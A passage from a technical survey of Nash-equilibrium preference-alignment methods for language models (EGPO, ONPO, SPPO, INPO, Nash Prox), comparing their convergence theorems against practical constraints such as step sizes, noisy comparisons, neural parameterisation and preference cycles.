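The theorem also limits the step size η to about 1/(2N). In the three-response game with a target gap of 0.02, τ is 0.0046 and η is at most 0.14, so the divergence takes about 1,500 rounds to fall by a factor of e. For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, N is about 10^901, so the permitted step size is far too small to use. A summary that lists the rate as 1/ε does not show this limitation.

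The uniform reference is another obstacle, since a model that gives every string the same probability writes random tokens. EGPO's training loss also draws pairs of responses uniformly and compares each response in a pair with a third. This third response comes from the current policy for the trial step and from the trial policy for the real step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most uniformly drawn responses would be meaningless. In their experiments, they instead sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing among the ten most likely tokens at each position. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* calls uniform sampling impractical for language models.

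### Optimistic multiplicative weights and ONPO

The optimistic method forecasts the next round's win rates from the last two rounds, without a trial step:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η [ 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ] )

If a response's win rate has risen from 52% to 53%, the update uses 54%. The formula uses the reference model only as the starting policy.

In the A, B, C game with η = 1, plain multiplicative weights increases a small divergence from equilibrium by about 1% per round. The optimistic update, the exact update and the look-ahead step without a penalty each reduce it by about 1%. With η = 10, the exact update halves the divergence, the look-ahead step leaves it unchanged, and the optimistic update increases it. Forecasts work only when the policy changes little between rounds, which is why these theorems limit the step size.

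Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, turned this update into a language-model method called Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). Each round samples pairs of responses from the current policy and uses the preference model to pick the winners. ONPO then trains two networks on these comparisons. The first is an auxiliary policy updated in every round so far, and the second takes another step from it using the same comparisons. The look-ahead therefore requires a second training run but no new comparisons, while EGPO must also sample from its trial policy.

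ONPO has two guarantees. The duality gap of its averaged policy shrinks like 1/T, and its last policy converges linearly if the equilibrium is unique. ONPO returns the last policy, so only the second guarantee applies to the model it produces.

A unique equilibrium is a strong assumption for text. If an equilibrium policy gives a response positive probability, and the preference model treats a paraphrase exactly like the original, then dividing their combined probability between the two in any proportion also gives an equilibrium. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria.

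Chen and colleagues replace the uniqueness assumption with full support, which means that some equilibrium policy gives every response a positive probability. They analyze policies with a separate parameter for each response and assume exact win rates. They prove that, after a burn-in period, the policy's divergence from one particular equilibrium falls by a constant factor per round.

Both the burn-in and the factor depend on the game, partly through two quantities, p and C. The first is the smallest probability in that equilibrium, and the second measures how sharply the win rates change when the policy leaves the set of equilibria. The burn-in grows like 1/(C⁴p⁶), and the rate afterwards is proportional to η²p³C².

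In the A, B, C game, p is 1/6 and C is 0.15. With η = 1/8, the burn-in formula gives about 800 rounds if we ignore its unspecified constant. The earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues (2020), which ONPO's last-policy theorem uses, gives about 6 × 10^16 rounds on the same basis, because it depends exponentially on 1/p. Even the new rate is pessimistic here, since it allows about 600,000 rounds for the divergence to fall by a factor of e, and near the equilibrium it actually takes about 6,400.

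### The theorems compared

Published comparisons sometimes disagree about what these methods guarantee. For MPO's last policy in the original game, Chen and colleagues list a 1/ε² bound, while Zhou and colleagues list only eventual convergence, which is the result proved in the MPO paper. Both list a guarantee for ONPO's average policy only. The table follows the theorems in the original papers.

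| Method | Policy covered | Game | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Last | Original | None given | Exact solution of every regularized game |
| COMAL | Last | Original | None given | Exact solutions, equilibrium with full support |
| Proximal-point self-play | Last | Regularized | Constant factor per outer round, plus solver error | Conditions on how parameters determine the policy |
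| EGPO, any fixed τ | Last | Regularized | Constant factor per round | Separate parameter per response, step size of about 1/(2N) or less |
| EGPO, τ chosen for a gap of ε | Last | Original, to within ε | About 1/(ηε) rounds | The same, plus a uniform reference and exact win rates |
| ONPO | Average | Original | 1/T | Exact updates |
| ONPO | Last | Original | Constant factor per round, depending on the game | Exact updates, unique equilibrium |
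| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last | Original | Constant factor per round after a burn-in, both depending on the game | Exact updates, separate parameter per response, equilibrium with full support |

None of the rows for the last policy in the original game combines a usable rate with assumptions that a language model meets.

### Why full support is a strong condition

Suppose every sensible response beats every nonsense string at least 90% of the time, and an equilibrium policy writes nonsense with probability q. A policy that writes only the sensible part of this mixture would tie with the sensible part and win at least 90% against the nonsense. Its win rate against the equilibrium policy would be at least

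(1 − q)/2 + 0.9q = 1/2 + 0.4q

No policy can win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy, so q must be zero. A single string that loses to every sensible response therefore rules out full support.

Almost all of the 10^901 possible strings of 200 tokens are nonsense. A neural language model gives nearly all of them positive probability, so COMAL's assumption about the starting model has the same problem. Restricting the game to plausible responses helps only partly, because the condition also fails if even one fluent but bad answer loses to all the good ones. It fails on any prompt with a majority winner, such as a factual question with one clearly best answer.

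Even when the condition holds, the bounds are weak if there are many responses. With 1,000 equally likely responses, p is 0.001 and the factor 1/p⁶ in the burn-in is 10^18. Chen and colleagues improved the dependence on 1/p from exponential to polynomial, which helps a great deal in small games, but the bounds are still too weak for text.

Training may still work well without full support, as it does in games with a majority winner, but the theorems that rely on full support do not apply.

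### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

As we saw earlier, optimistic multiplicative weights can stall for a long time in some two-action games. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) prove the same in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* for a broad class of algorithms that choose each policy from the running totals of past payoffs. For arbitrarily small δ, they give a game in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after about 1/δ rounds.

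In this game, the row player pays the column player the following amounts:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses row 2 with probability δ/(1 + δ), about 1% at δ = 0.01, and the column player splits almost evenly. Starting from equal probabilities, the run has three stages:

1. The column player moves toward column 2, which makes row 1 cheaper. The row player soon chooses row 1 almost every time.
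2. Column 1 now pays more than column 2, but by at most δ per round. The column player needs about 1/δ rounds to return to an even split, and in the meantime the row player's totals build up a large lead for row 1.
3. Once the column player passes the even split, row 2 becomes cheaper. Row 1's lead takes another 1/δ rounds or so to wear off, so the column player keeps moving toward column 1 and the duality gap becomes large.

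In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 2 fell below e^(−50). Cai and colleagues had to calculate with 1,000 digits to track it. An algorithm that learned only from sampled actions would no longer sample row 2.

A simple construction turns this game into a preference game with four responses. Each response consists of a row and a column. Comparing two responses means playing the game twice with the roles swapped, and the probability that a response wins is 1/2 plus half the net payment to it. If self-play starts from equal probabilities, optimistic multiplicative weights in this preference game repeats the original run with half the step size, and the duality gaps are the same. The lower bound therefore applies to preference games too.

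The new game has an equilibrium policy that gives all four responses positive probability, so Chen and colleagues' theorem also applies to this game. The theorem is consistent with the lower bound because it guarantees fast convergence only after a burn-in that depends on the game. The smallest equilibrium probability is about δ/2, so the theorem's bound on the burn-in grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁶. The lower bound on the wait is about 1/δ.

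Every game can converge exponentially fast even though no single rate holds for all games. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the gap after T rounds is exp(−δT), where δ > 0 depends on the game. After 1,000 rounds, the gap is negligible at δ = 0.1, 0.37 at δ = 0.001 and 0.99 at δ = 0.00001. However large T is, some game still has a gap close to 1. A developer who does not know the constants for a given prompt therefore cannot tell from such a theorem whether training has lasted long enough.

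Cai and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of forgetting. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent adds payoffs directly to the probabilities and then projects the result onto valid distributions. It avoids the delay because a probability that reaches zero stops there, with no record of how badly the action did before. Its last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the numbers of actions. But both Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues point out that the projection is impractical for a neural network.

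A KL penalty also reduces the influence of earlier rounds. In EGPO's update, the exponent 1 − ητ slightly lowers the weight of all earlier win rates in each round, so that weight falls to about 37% after 1/(ητ) rounds. This is why EGPO's convergence rate does not depend on a hidden property of the game. The drawback is that the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model.

COMAL and MPO repeatedly move the reference policy, so earlier rounds continue to affect later ones. In their exact solutions, each log-probability is again a running total of past win rates. The lower bound does not formally cover these methods, but neither has a convergence rate that would rule out a similar delay.

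### Playing the running average

A 2025 construction gets around the lower bound by making the last policy an average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, run an algorithm such as optimistic multiplicative weights in the background. In round t, each player plays the average of the background policies so far:

π̄_t = (1/t) · (π_1 + … + π_t)

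The background algorithm needs win rates against π_t, but the players see only win rates against π̄_t. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, subtraction recovers the missing ones:

P(y ≻ π_t) = t · P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) · P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1})

The background algorithm therefore produces the same policies as it would on its own, and the policy in play is always their average. With optimistic multiplicative weights and two players who each have N responses, the duality gap after T rounds is at most 4 log N / T. This bound doesn't require full support or a unique equilibrium, and it has no hidden constant that depends on the game.

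In the three-response game, 220 rounds guarantee a win rate of 49%. For 200-token responses with the vocabulary above, log N is about 2,075 and the same guarantee takes about 415,000 rounds. Unlike EGPO's bound, this number depends on N only through its logarithm. Cai and colleagues report a similar logarithmic dependence for the regularized extragradient method on which EGPO is based, so EGPO's tiny step size may be an artifact of the proof.

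For a language model, the construction would require distilling the running average into a single network in every round, which would introduce the copying errors described earlier.

Recovering the win rates by subtraction is also sensitive to error. If each measured win rate is off by up to half a percentage point, the recovered value in round 100 can be off by 99.5 points. When players see only the outcome of one comparison at a time, Cai and colleagues need long blocks of repeated play to estimate the win rates, and their bound shrinks more slowly, at order (N/T)^(1/5) up to logarithmic factors. With N = 10^901, the bound is too large to be useful for any feasible training run.

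A developer doesn't need the subtraction, because the same developer controls both players and can sample from π_t directly. The developer also doesn't need to play the average during training. Cai and colleagues note that a trivial method can run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and output the average in round T. Their construction is stronger because its bound holds after every round, which matters when players must act throughout the game or when the stopping time isn't known in advance. A developer who ships one model at the end could train with ONPO, keep the checkpoints and distill their average once.

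## Short training, noisy comparisons and neural networks

Most of the theorems assume many rounds, exact win rates and a separate parameter for every response. In real training, there are only a few rounds, win rates are estimated from a handful of sampled responses per prompt, and one neural network represents the whole policy. Every theorem also assumes the preference model is correct, so errors in that model add to the losses described here.

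### The bounds at the length of real runs

Wu and colleagues trained SPPO for three rounds. Under the regret bound, the averaged policy can fall short of a 50% win rate by up to √( KL / 2T ), where KL is the distance from the starting policy to the best fixed response and T is the number of rounds. With three equally likely responses and three rounds, this is √( 1.10 / 6 ), or 0.43, so the theorem guarantees a win rate of only about 7%. If the best response is a text with a log-probability of −200 nats under the starting model, the bound after three rounds is 5.8, although no shortfall can exceed 0.5. In that case, the theorem guarantees nothing in the first 400 rounds, and guaranteeing a 45% win rate takes 40,000 rounds.

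These figures assume the best step size, which is about 1.7 for the three responses and 23 for the text. Wu and colleagues used 1,000, which gives a bound on average regret of about 125 wins per round. Each round had about 310 gradient steps (20,000 prompts in batches of 64), but counting these steps as rounds would not help. The algorithm sampled and judged responses only at the start of each round, so the policy faced just three different opponents.

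For Nash-MD, the last policy's distance from the regularized equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of at most 0.005 nats guarantees a loss of at most five percentage points. The bound guarantees this distance after about 1,600/τ² rounds, or 16 million at τ = 0.01. The table applies the bounds to published runs, with the step sizes from the theorems and, for SPPO, the 200-nat text.

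| Run | Rounds | τ | Bound after those rounds | Rounds for a loss of five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, averaged policy | 3 | none | shortfall of 5.8 | 40,000 |
| Nash-MD, last policy | 10,000 | 0.008 | 12.5 nats | 25 million |
| INPO, last policy | 3 | 0.0017 | 2.9 million nats | 2.3 billion |

Even an untrained model has a better bound than the one for INPO. In the regularized game, π\*_τ gets at least 1/2 against the reference model, so

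P(π\*_τ ≻ π_ref) − τ KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_ref) ≥ 1/2

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the reference model is at most 1/(2τ) nats from the equilibrium, which is 300 nats for the τ in the INPO experiments. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives a tighter bound than this only after 64/τ rounds, or about 38,000. For Nash-MD, the reference model is at most 62.5 nats from the equilibrium, so the theorem's bound of 12.5 nats does show progress if each of the 10,000 gradient steps counts as an exact update.

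COMAL has a convergence rate only for its inner loop. Liu and colleagues ran 12 iterations of that loop before first replacing the reference model. By that bound, 12 exact updates at the largest allowed step size would remove about 11% of the distance to the current regularized equilibrium when τ = 0.1, and about 0.1% when τ = 0.01. Their convergence theorem assumes that the inner loop is solved exactly, and neither result is close to that.

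After three rounds, the theorem's upper bound is too loose to show whether a policy is good or bad. In the A, B, C game, three rounds of multiplicative weights at the best step size produce an averaged policy with a worst-case win rate of 46.0%, far above the guaranteed 7%. The guarantee is this low because the bound has to cover games in which win rates range from 0% to 100%, while here they stay between 43% and 54%. The example doesn't show that training helped, since the starting policy already guarantees 46.7%.

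### Learning from sampled comparisons

Suppose each round supplies only one comparison, in which each player draws a response from its policy and the players learn who won. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how fast the duality gap can then shrink. After t comparisons, the averaged policy can reach a gap of order t^(−1/2). If the players do not see each other's responses, the last policy's gap can shrink no faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Fiegel and coauthors established these limits in 2025 and 2026.

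Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.02 takes 2,500 comparisons for the averaged policy. For the last policy, it takes 125,000 in expectation and 6.25 million with high probability. A developer who trains one model needs the high-probability figure, because an expectation averages over many runs, some of which may end badly.

The difference comes from exploration. A learner has to try responses that may be bad to find out how good they are. An average can still be good despite some bad rounds, but a last-iterate guarantee requires a reasonably good policy in every round.

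Games make this harder than ordinary trial and error, because judging one response can require comparisons between others. Hait and colleagues give an example that translates directly into preferences. Suppose X always beats Y, X ties with Z, and Y beats Z 51% of the time. To find out whether always writing Z guarantees a win rate of 50% or only 49%, the learner must compare Y with Z. But Y always loses to X, so a policy that writes Y often enough to learn this quickly is a poor policy.

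As a simple remedy, both players can pick a response uniformly at random in a fraction ε of rounds and use their best current estimate in the rest. Two responses that appear only through exploration are then compared in about ε² of the rounds. After t rounds, the error in their estimated win rate is about 1/(ε√t), while exploration adds about ε to the gap. The two terms balance at ε = t^(−1/4), so this method converges at the slow rate even when both players see both responses.

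### How 2026 algorithms close the gap

In preference learning, the developer generates both responses, so they always know which responses were compared. Hait and colleagues prove that this information is enough for the last policy to reach the t^(−1/2) rate with high probability.

Their algorithm divides training into epochs, each twice as long as the last, and keeps the policies fixed within an epoch. After each epoch, it estimates every pair's win rate from that epoch's comparisons, then solves the estimated game with a penalty proportional to the sum of log(1/π(y)) over all responses. This penalty grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, so every response keeps some chance of appearing. Unlike uniform exploration, the penalty gives weaker responses less probability.

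With d possible responses, their bound on the gap is of order d²/√t, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to √(d/t), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. As in the running-average construction, its algorithm plays an average of policies that learn in the background, but it weights the average and combines it with an earlier baseline. When a background policy strongly favors responses that the played policy rarely writes, the estimates become noisy, so the algorithm gives that round less weight.

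The improved rate still has large constants. Zhang's algorithm runs in phases, and each phase halves the guaranteed gap. With three responses and 95% confidence, the first phase takes at least 8.7 million comparisons under the published formulas. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, so the gap starts at its largest possible value, 2, and the first phase reduces it to 1. At that point, the better of the two players' policies is only guaranteed to win at least 25% of the time.

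The rate is still slow if the players cannot observe their opponent. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a t^(−1/4) rate for players who choose from general convex sets and see only their own expected payoff.

The separation matters most when a model serves users while it is still learning. A developer who trains first and releases later can explore with bad policies and compute a good one at the end. For that developer, the harder constraint is d, the number of possible responses. In the worst case, reaching a gap of ε on a single prompt takes at least on the order of d/ε² comparisons. Zhang and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt for INPO and made eleven comparisons. Even if those eight were the only possible responses, a gap of 0.02 would take on the order of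 20,000 comparisons. Real runs can make up the difference only by learning from other prompts, and these theorems do not cover that kind of learning.

### Noise in the updates

Zhou and colleagues analyze what happens to EGPO when the win rates in each update are estimates. They assume that the errors average to zero, are independent across responses and have a spread described by σ². The expected distance from the regularized equilibrium is then at most

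(1 − ητ)^T · KL(π\*_τ ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3N) / τ

where N is the number of possible responses. The first term shrinks as quickly as it does with exact win rates. The second is a noise floor, which neither more rounds nor smaller steps reduce in this bound.

An estimate from n comparisons has σ² of at most 1/(4n). With three responses, τ = 0.01 and one comparison per estimate, the floor is about 220 nats. Lowering the floor to 0.005 nats takes about 44,000 comparisons per estimate. For 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000, the same calculation gives about 41 million comparisons per estimate. These figures are again upper bounds, and noise may do much less damage in practice.

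The theorem for INPO's last policy assumes exact updates, and Zhang and colleagues leave the finite-sample analysis to future work. Their sampling also adds a systematic error that more data would not remove. They prove that their loss has the right minimum when both responses in a pair come directly from the current policy, and they call this condition crucial. In their experiments, they instead paired the best of eight responses with the worst and kept the pair only if the best one won a final comparison.

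Selection of this kind can change the target a lot. Suppose one response beats another 60% of the time. At the step size in the experiments, a fit to this pair alone sets the log-ratio in INPO's loss to 20 nats if the data contain the response's wins and losses in that proportion, and to 100 nats if they contain only its wins.

SPPO needs an estimated win rate for each response. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, estimated each one's win rate against all five, and trained on the two with the highest and lowest scores. When they used only those two responses for the estimates, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used all five. This suggests that SPPO can work with rough estimates. But the estimates came from PairRM, which returns a probability for each pair instead of a single win or loss, so the test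 did not include the noise of individual human judgments.

### Stopping before the loss is minimal

SPPO, INPO, COMAL and ONPO define each new policy as the exact minimizer of a loss. In practice, training stops after some gradient steps on that loss. Zhou and colleagues point out that the resulting errors accumulate over rounds and that the usual theorems do not account for them.

In the SPPO experiments, Wu and colleagues set the learning-rate schedule for 18 epochs, with the first tenth as a warm-up. But they stopped early and started the next round from the model at the end of the first epoch, when the learning rate was still rising.

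Training to the minimum would not have produced the theorem's update either. The exact regression target contains log Z_t, which the experiments replace with η/2. In the A, B, C game, B and C each win 53.3% of the time against the policy that picks each response equally often. At η = 1,000, the simplified loss therefore has a target that multiplies their probabilities by e³³, which no policy can meet because each is already one third. The trained model is some compromise, and nobody knows which step size of the exact update would produce it.

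Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner minimization by showing that one gradient step on a suitable loss equals one EGPO update, if the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The same method works for Nash-MD. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with both the single-step version of Nash-MD and the earlier policy-gradient version. The single-step version won about 73% of its comparisons with the reference model, while the policy-gradient version won 55%. The single-step version also won about 70% of direct comparisons between the two. Zhou and colleagues credit the single-step loss, but the two versions also came from different training code, which may explain part of the difference. The result still shows that two implementations of the same theoretical algorithm can perform very differently.

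Chen and colleagues tested inner minimization in artificial games with 100 responses, using neural networks as policies. SPPO, MPO and ONPO, with ten inner gradient steps per round, failed to converge even after an extensive search for good settings. These methods took 3 to 10 times as long to run as those without an inner loop, and more inner steps would have made them even slower. Optimistic multiplicative weights, implemented with single gradient steps, reached a lower duality gap than the other methods.

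This supports the single-step approach but is weaker evidence about text. Chen and colleagues built most of their games by choosing some random policies and constructing preferences under which those policies tie with every response. Such games have an equilibrium that uses every response. This is the main assumption of their theorem, and text does not satisfy it. They did not have the computing resources to test the method on a language model.

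### One network for all prompts

If a policy has a separate parameter for every prompt and response, training on one prompt doesn't change its answers to the others. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may be unable to represent the equilibrium policy. Suppose two prompts are equally common and a policy must answer "yes" with the same probability to both. On one prompt "yes" beats "no" 60% of the time, and on the other "no" beats "yes" 90% of the time. The policy does best by always answering "no", which guarantees a 45% win rate against any opponent, while an unrestricted policy can guarantee 50%.

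Large networks are much more flexible, but the payoff is no longer a convex function of the parameters, so training may get stuck. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves last-iterate convergence for policies with shared parameters by assuming that training does not get stuck. The analysis starts with plain self-play, in which each step follows the gradient of the regularized payoff against the current policy. For pairs of sampled responses, this is essentially the same as online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to the policy's own responses.

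The theorem makes five assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the policy by at most G times as much.
- The payoff is a smooth function of the parameters.
- The squared gradient is at least 2m times the policy's shortfall in the regularized game, up to a small error. Training therefore cannot stall far from equilibrium.
- Any clipping or projection after a step does not increase the shortfall.
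- The gradient estimates have little bias, and their noise falls as the batch grows.

The third assumption is the strongest. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* verifies the conditions for a policy with a separate parameter for each response and for a technical class of policies whose gradients carry enough information in every direction. The proof does not show that a transformer (the usual language-model architecture) belongs to that class. The error allowed by the third assumption also limits the final result, so a network that cannot represent the equilibrium will fall short of it however long it trains.

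### Instability in plain self-play

Under these assumptions, plain self-play converges if τm ≥ G². The condition arises because each update changes the opponent as well as the policy. A step that improves the policy against its old opponent may make it do worse against the best reply to the new one. The penalty must be strong enough to keep that best reply from moving too far.

For a policy with separate parameters, the required τ depends on the smallest probability the reference model gives to any response. For text, this probability is tiny, so the condition may rule out the weak penalties developers use.

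When the objective is fixed, shrinking the step size is usually enough to average out noise in the comparisons. Here the noise also changes the opponent, so the proof needs batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps. With these batches, reaching a shortfall of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a single prompt. This matches the t^(−1/2) rate, but only for the regularized game. The general result for many prompts requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons. At ε = 0.02, the two figures are again 2,500 and 6.25 million, before constants.

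The proximal version removes the condition on τ by adding a second penalty, toward the previous outer iterate. If this penalty is ten times as strong as the one toward the reference model, the inner game behaves as if τ were 11 times larger. The second penalty disappears as the outer iterates converge, so the method still reaches the equilibrium for the original τ. Its last policy converges with high probability, and the number of comparisons grows at the same rate as before.

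*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether plain self-play needs the condition. In experiments on an artificial game with varying prompts, the shortfall of online IPO and all the other baselines rose at times. The paper takes this as evidence that the condition is necessary. These increases show that training can be unstable, but a method can still converge if its shortfall sometimes rises. EGPO's look-ahead step also failed to stabilize training in this game, although in theory it is enough when every response has its own parameter.

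The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, had the smallest shortfall in the artificial game. In a test on a Gemma model with four billion parameters, with a larger model as the judge, Nash Prox won 56.3% of its comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO. Both figures have a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. The high-probability theorem does not cover this run, because Nash Prox replaces the outer iterates with a moving average of weights.

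The two experiments rank the baselines differently. Online DPO diverged in the artificial game, as expected of a method that does not aim for the equilibrium, but in the language model experiment it beat online IPO 52.8% of the time.

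## One response per prompt

Suppose training produces an exact equilibrium policy of the original game, and the model is sampled at temperature 1. A user who sends one prompt still gets one response, while the guaranteed 50% win rate is an average over the random draw of the response, the raters who might judge it, and prompts. If no response beats all the others, a majority of raters would have preferred some other response to whichever one the model draws.

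### Before and after the draw

In the A, B, C game, the equilibrium policy draws each response with the probability shown here. The last two columns give the rival response that does best against it.

| Response drawn | Probability | Best rival | Raters who prefer the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | C | 80% |
| B | 1/2 | A | 60% |
| C | 1/6 | B | 70% |

A rival model wins at most half the time if it must answer without seeing the drawn response, but 68.3% of the time on average if it sees that response first.

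Social choice theory separates fairness before a random draw (*ex ante*) from fairness after it (*ex post*), and the equilibrium guarantee is *ex ante*. If two equally large groups want different things and toss a coin to decide, both have the same chance before the toss, but one gets nothing afterwards.

The difference matters less to people who use a model often. Over 1,000 prompts like this one, the equilibrium policy would win about 500 comparisons, give or take 16, against a rival that cannot see its draws. Someone who asks a single important question gets only one draw. If a service reuses its first answer to a common prompt, or fixes the random seed, all its users share one draw. If that draw is A, a competitor who notices can answer C and win 80% of the time.

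A service could also avoid relying on one draw by presenting several outputs at once or by choosing the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, both of which Halpern and colleagues mention. Both change the product, and the minimax theorem doesn't cover them.

### Averages over prompts and raters

An exact equilibrium policy that can treat prompts separately wins at least half the time on each one, but an approximate one can fail badly on a few. Suppose a policy has a worst-case win rate of 50% on 98% of prompts, but on the other 2% some rival response always beats whatever it writes. Its overall worst-case win rate is 0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 0% = 49%, which is only one percentage point below 50%, even though the shortfall on the bad prompts is fifty points. A service that answers a million prompts a day would give 20,000 of these losing responses.

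The average over raters can hide a similar loss even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A while the other 40% prefer B. The equilibrium policy always answers A. Against a policy that always answers B, it wins 60% of comparisons overall but none among the people who prefer B.

A win rate also does not measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because both produce a win rate of 50%.

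Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee about average satisfaction that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved. It assumes that each rater has a hidden score between 0 and 1 for every response, and that when two scores differ by d, the rater picks the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ηd)). A larger η therefore means more reliable choices. The theorem bounds the ratio of the highest average score any policy could achieve to the equilibrium policy's average score. For large η, this ratio is at most about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower bound than that. For ordinary reward-model training without a KL penalty, the ratio can be at least about η.

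If we ignore terms that vanish as η grows, η = 20 gives a ratio of 10 for the equilibrium policy. In the worst case, users would then get a tenth of the satisfaction they could have had, again averaged over draws. Some response in the mixture must score at least as high as the mixture's average, but we cannot tell which one from the comparisons.

### When the equilibrium mixes responses

If the equilibrium policy always gives the same response, the output doesn't depend on a random draw. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy is deterministic if and only if some response is a majority winner. In that case, the policy always gives the winning response.

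In a symmetric game, a deterministic equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every other response. If there are no ties, it wins more than half the time, so its response is a majority winner. Conversely, if a majority winner exists, it wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives a different response, because it ties with itself and beats everything else. Only the policy that always gives the majority winner can therefore be an equilibrium.

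The equilibrium policy can be deterministic even when some preferences form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium policy always gives the fourth response, so a deterministic policy loses nothing.

When no majority winner exists, the equilibrium policy uses at least three responses, again assuming no ties. It cannot use only two, because one of them would beat the other and therefore win more than half the time against the mixture.

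The equilibrium does not represent preferences proportionally, although Liu, Long and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. In another of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and one response in each pair wins with probability 2/3. The only equilibrium policy gives three of the responses with equal probability and never gives the fourth, even though two thirds of raters prefer the fourth to one of those three.

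Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask whether a different payoff could produce proportional shares. They replace each win rate P(y ≻ y′) with a function Ψ of it and prove that no smooth, learnable Ψ can guarantee in general that the unique equilibrium matches a target policy, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Proportional shares would also conflict with the guarantee of winning half the time. In the example with a 60% majority for A, a policy that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time wins only 46% of the time against a rival that always answers A.

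Shi and colleagues also find that majority winners are robust. Always giving the majority winner remains the unique equilibrium for every Ψ that

- maps win rates of at least 1/2 to values of at least Ψ(1/2)
- maps win rates below 1/2 to values below Ψ(1/2)

An imperfect preference model is a distortion of this kind. If it gets the direction of every majority right, it can be wrong about the sizes and still lead to the right response. But in a cycle the sizes matter, which is why counting the three majorities equally in the earlier A, B, C game lowered the guarantee to 46.7%.

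### How rare majority winners are under the Luce model

Liu, Long and colleagues estimate how often a majority winner exists when a fixed panel of m people ranks n responses. They use the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. Each person independently builds a ranking from the top, picking each next response from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two positive constants as n grows.

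Up to logarithmic factors, the probability of a majority winner is then of order n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n with three people, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the probability with 10,000 responses is about 1% for three people and about 0.2% for five. The probability still goes to zero if more than half of the panel follows the Luce model, however the rest rank the responses.

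The constants are large, however. With three people and equal weights, the explicit upper bound falls below 1 only when there are more than about 10^30 responses. There are far more strings of 200 tokens than that, but the theorem's assumption of bounded weights does not fit them. Bounded weights imply that the worst string beats the best with at least some fixed probability, however many strings there are, but most strings are nonsense and practically never beat a good answer.

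The size of the panel matters even more. Under the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has no cycles, so the response with the largest weight is a majority winner in the population. Suppose one response has a weight of 1.5 and 9,999 others each have a weight of 1. Then 60% of the population prefers the first response to any given one of the others. A random panel of 1,001 people would make it the majority winner more than 99.999% of the time. A panel of three would rarely have a majority winner.

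In this model the cycles therefore come from the panel's small size. The theorem describes a preference model that copies the votes of a few annotators. It is much less informative about a model that correctly predicts what a randomly chosen person would prefer, which is how Munos and colleagues interpret the preference model. A real population can still have cycles, because groups with different tastes do not share one set of weights.

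The Luce model also fails measurably. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. The factor was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation. People probably compare similar models on the few details that differ. A correction improved the predicted odds but barely changed the models' ranking, so this failure does not imply cycles.

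### Measured rates of preference cycles

The best recent data on human preferences concern images. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers rank four generated images per prompt. Each group judged several criteria, such as typography and color, with 80 prompts per criterion. Majority preferences contained a cycle on 5 to 12 of the 80, depending on the criterion, while random rankings would produce cycles on about 17 (21%). Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual noise, rather than splitting into factions with opposing tastes. If so, larger panels should show fewer cycles.

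They also drew groups of five raters and four items from older datasets, which gives comparable rates for sushi, films and photo-style images.

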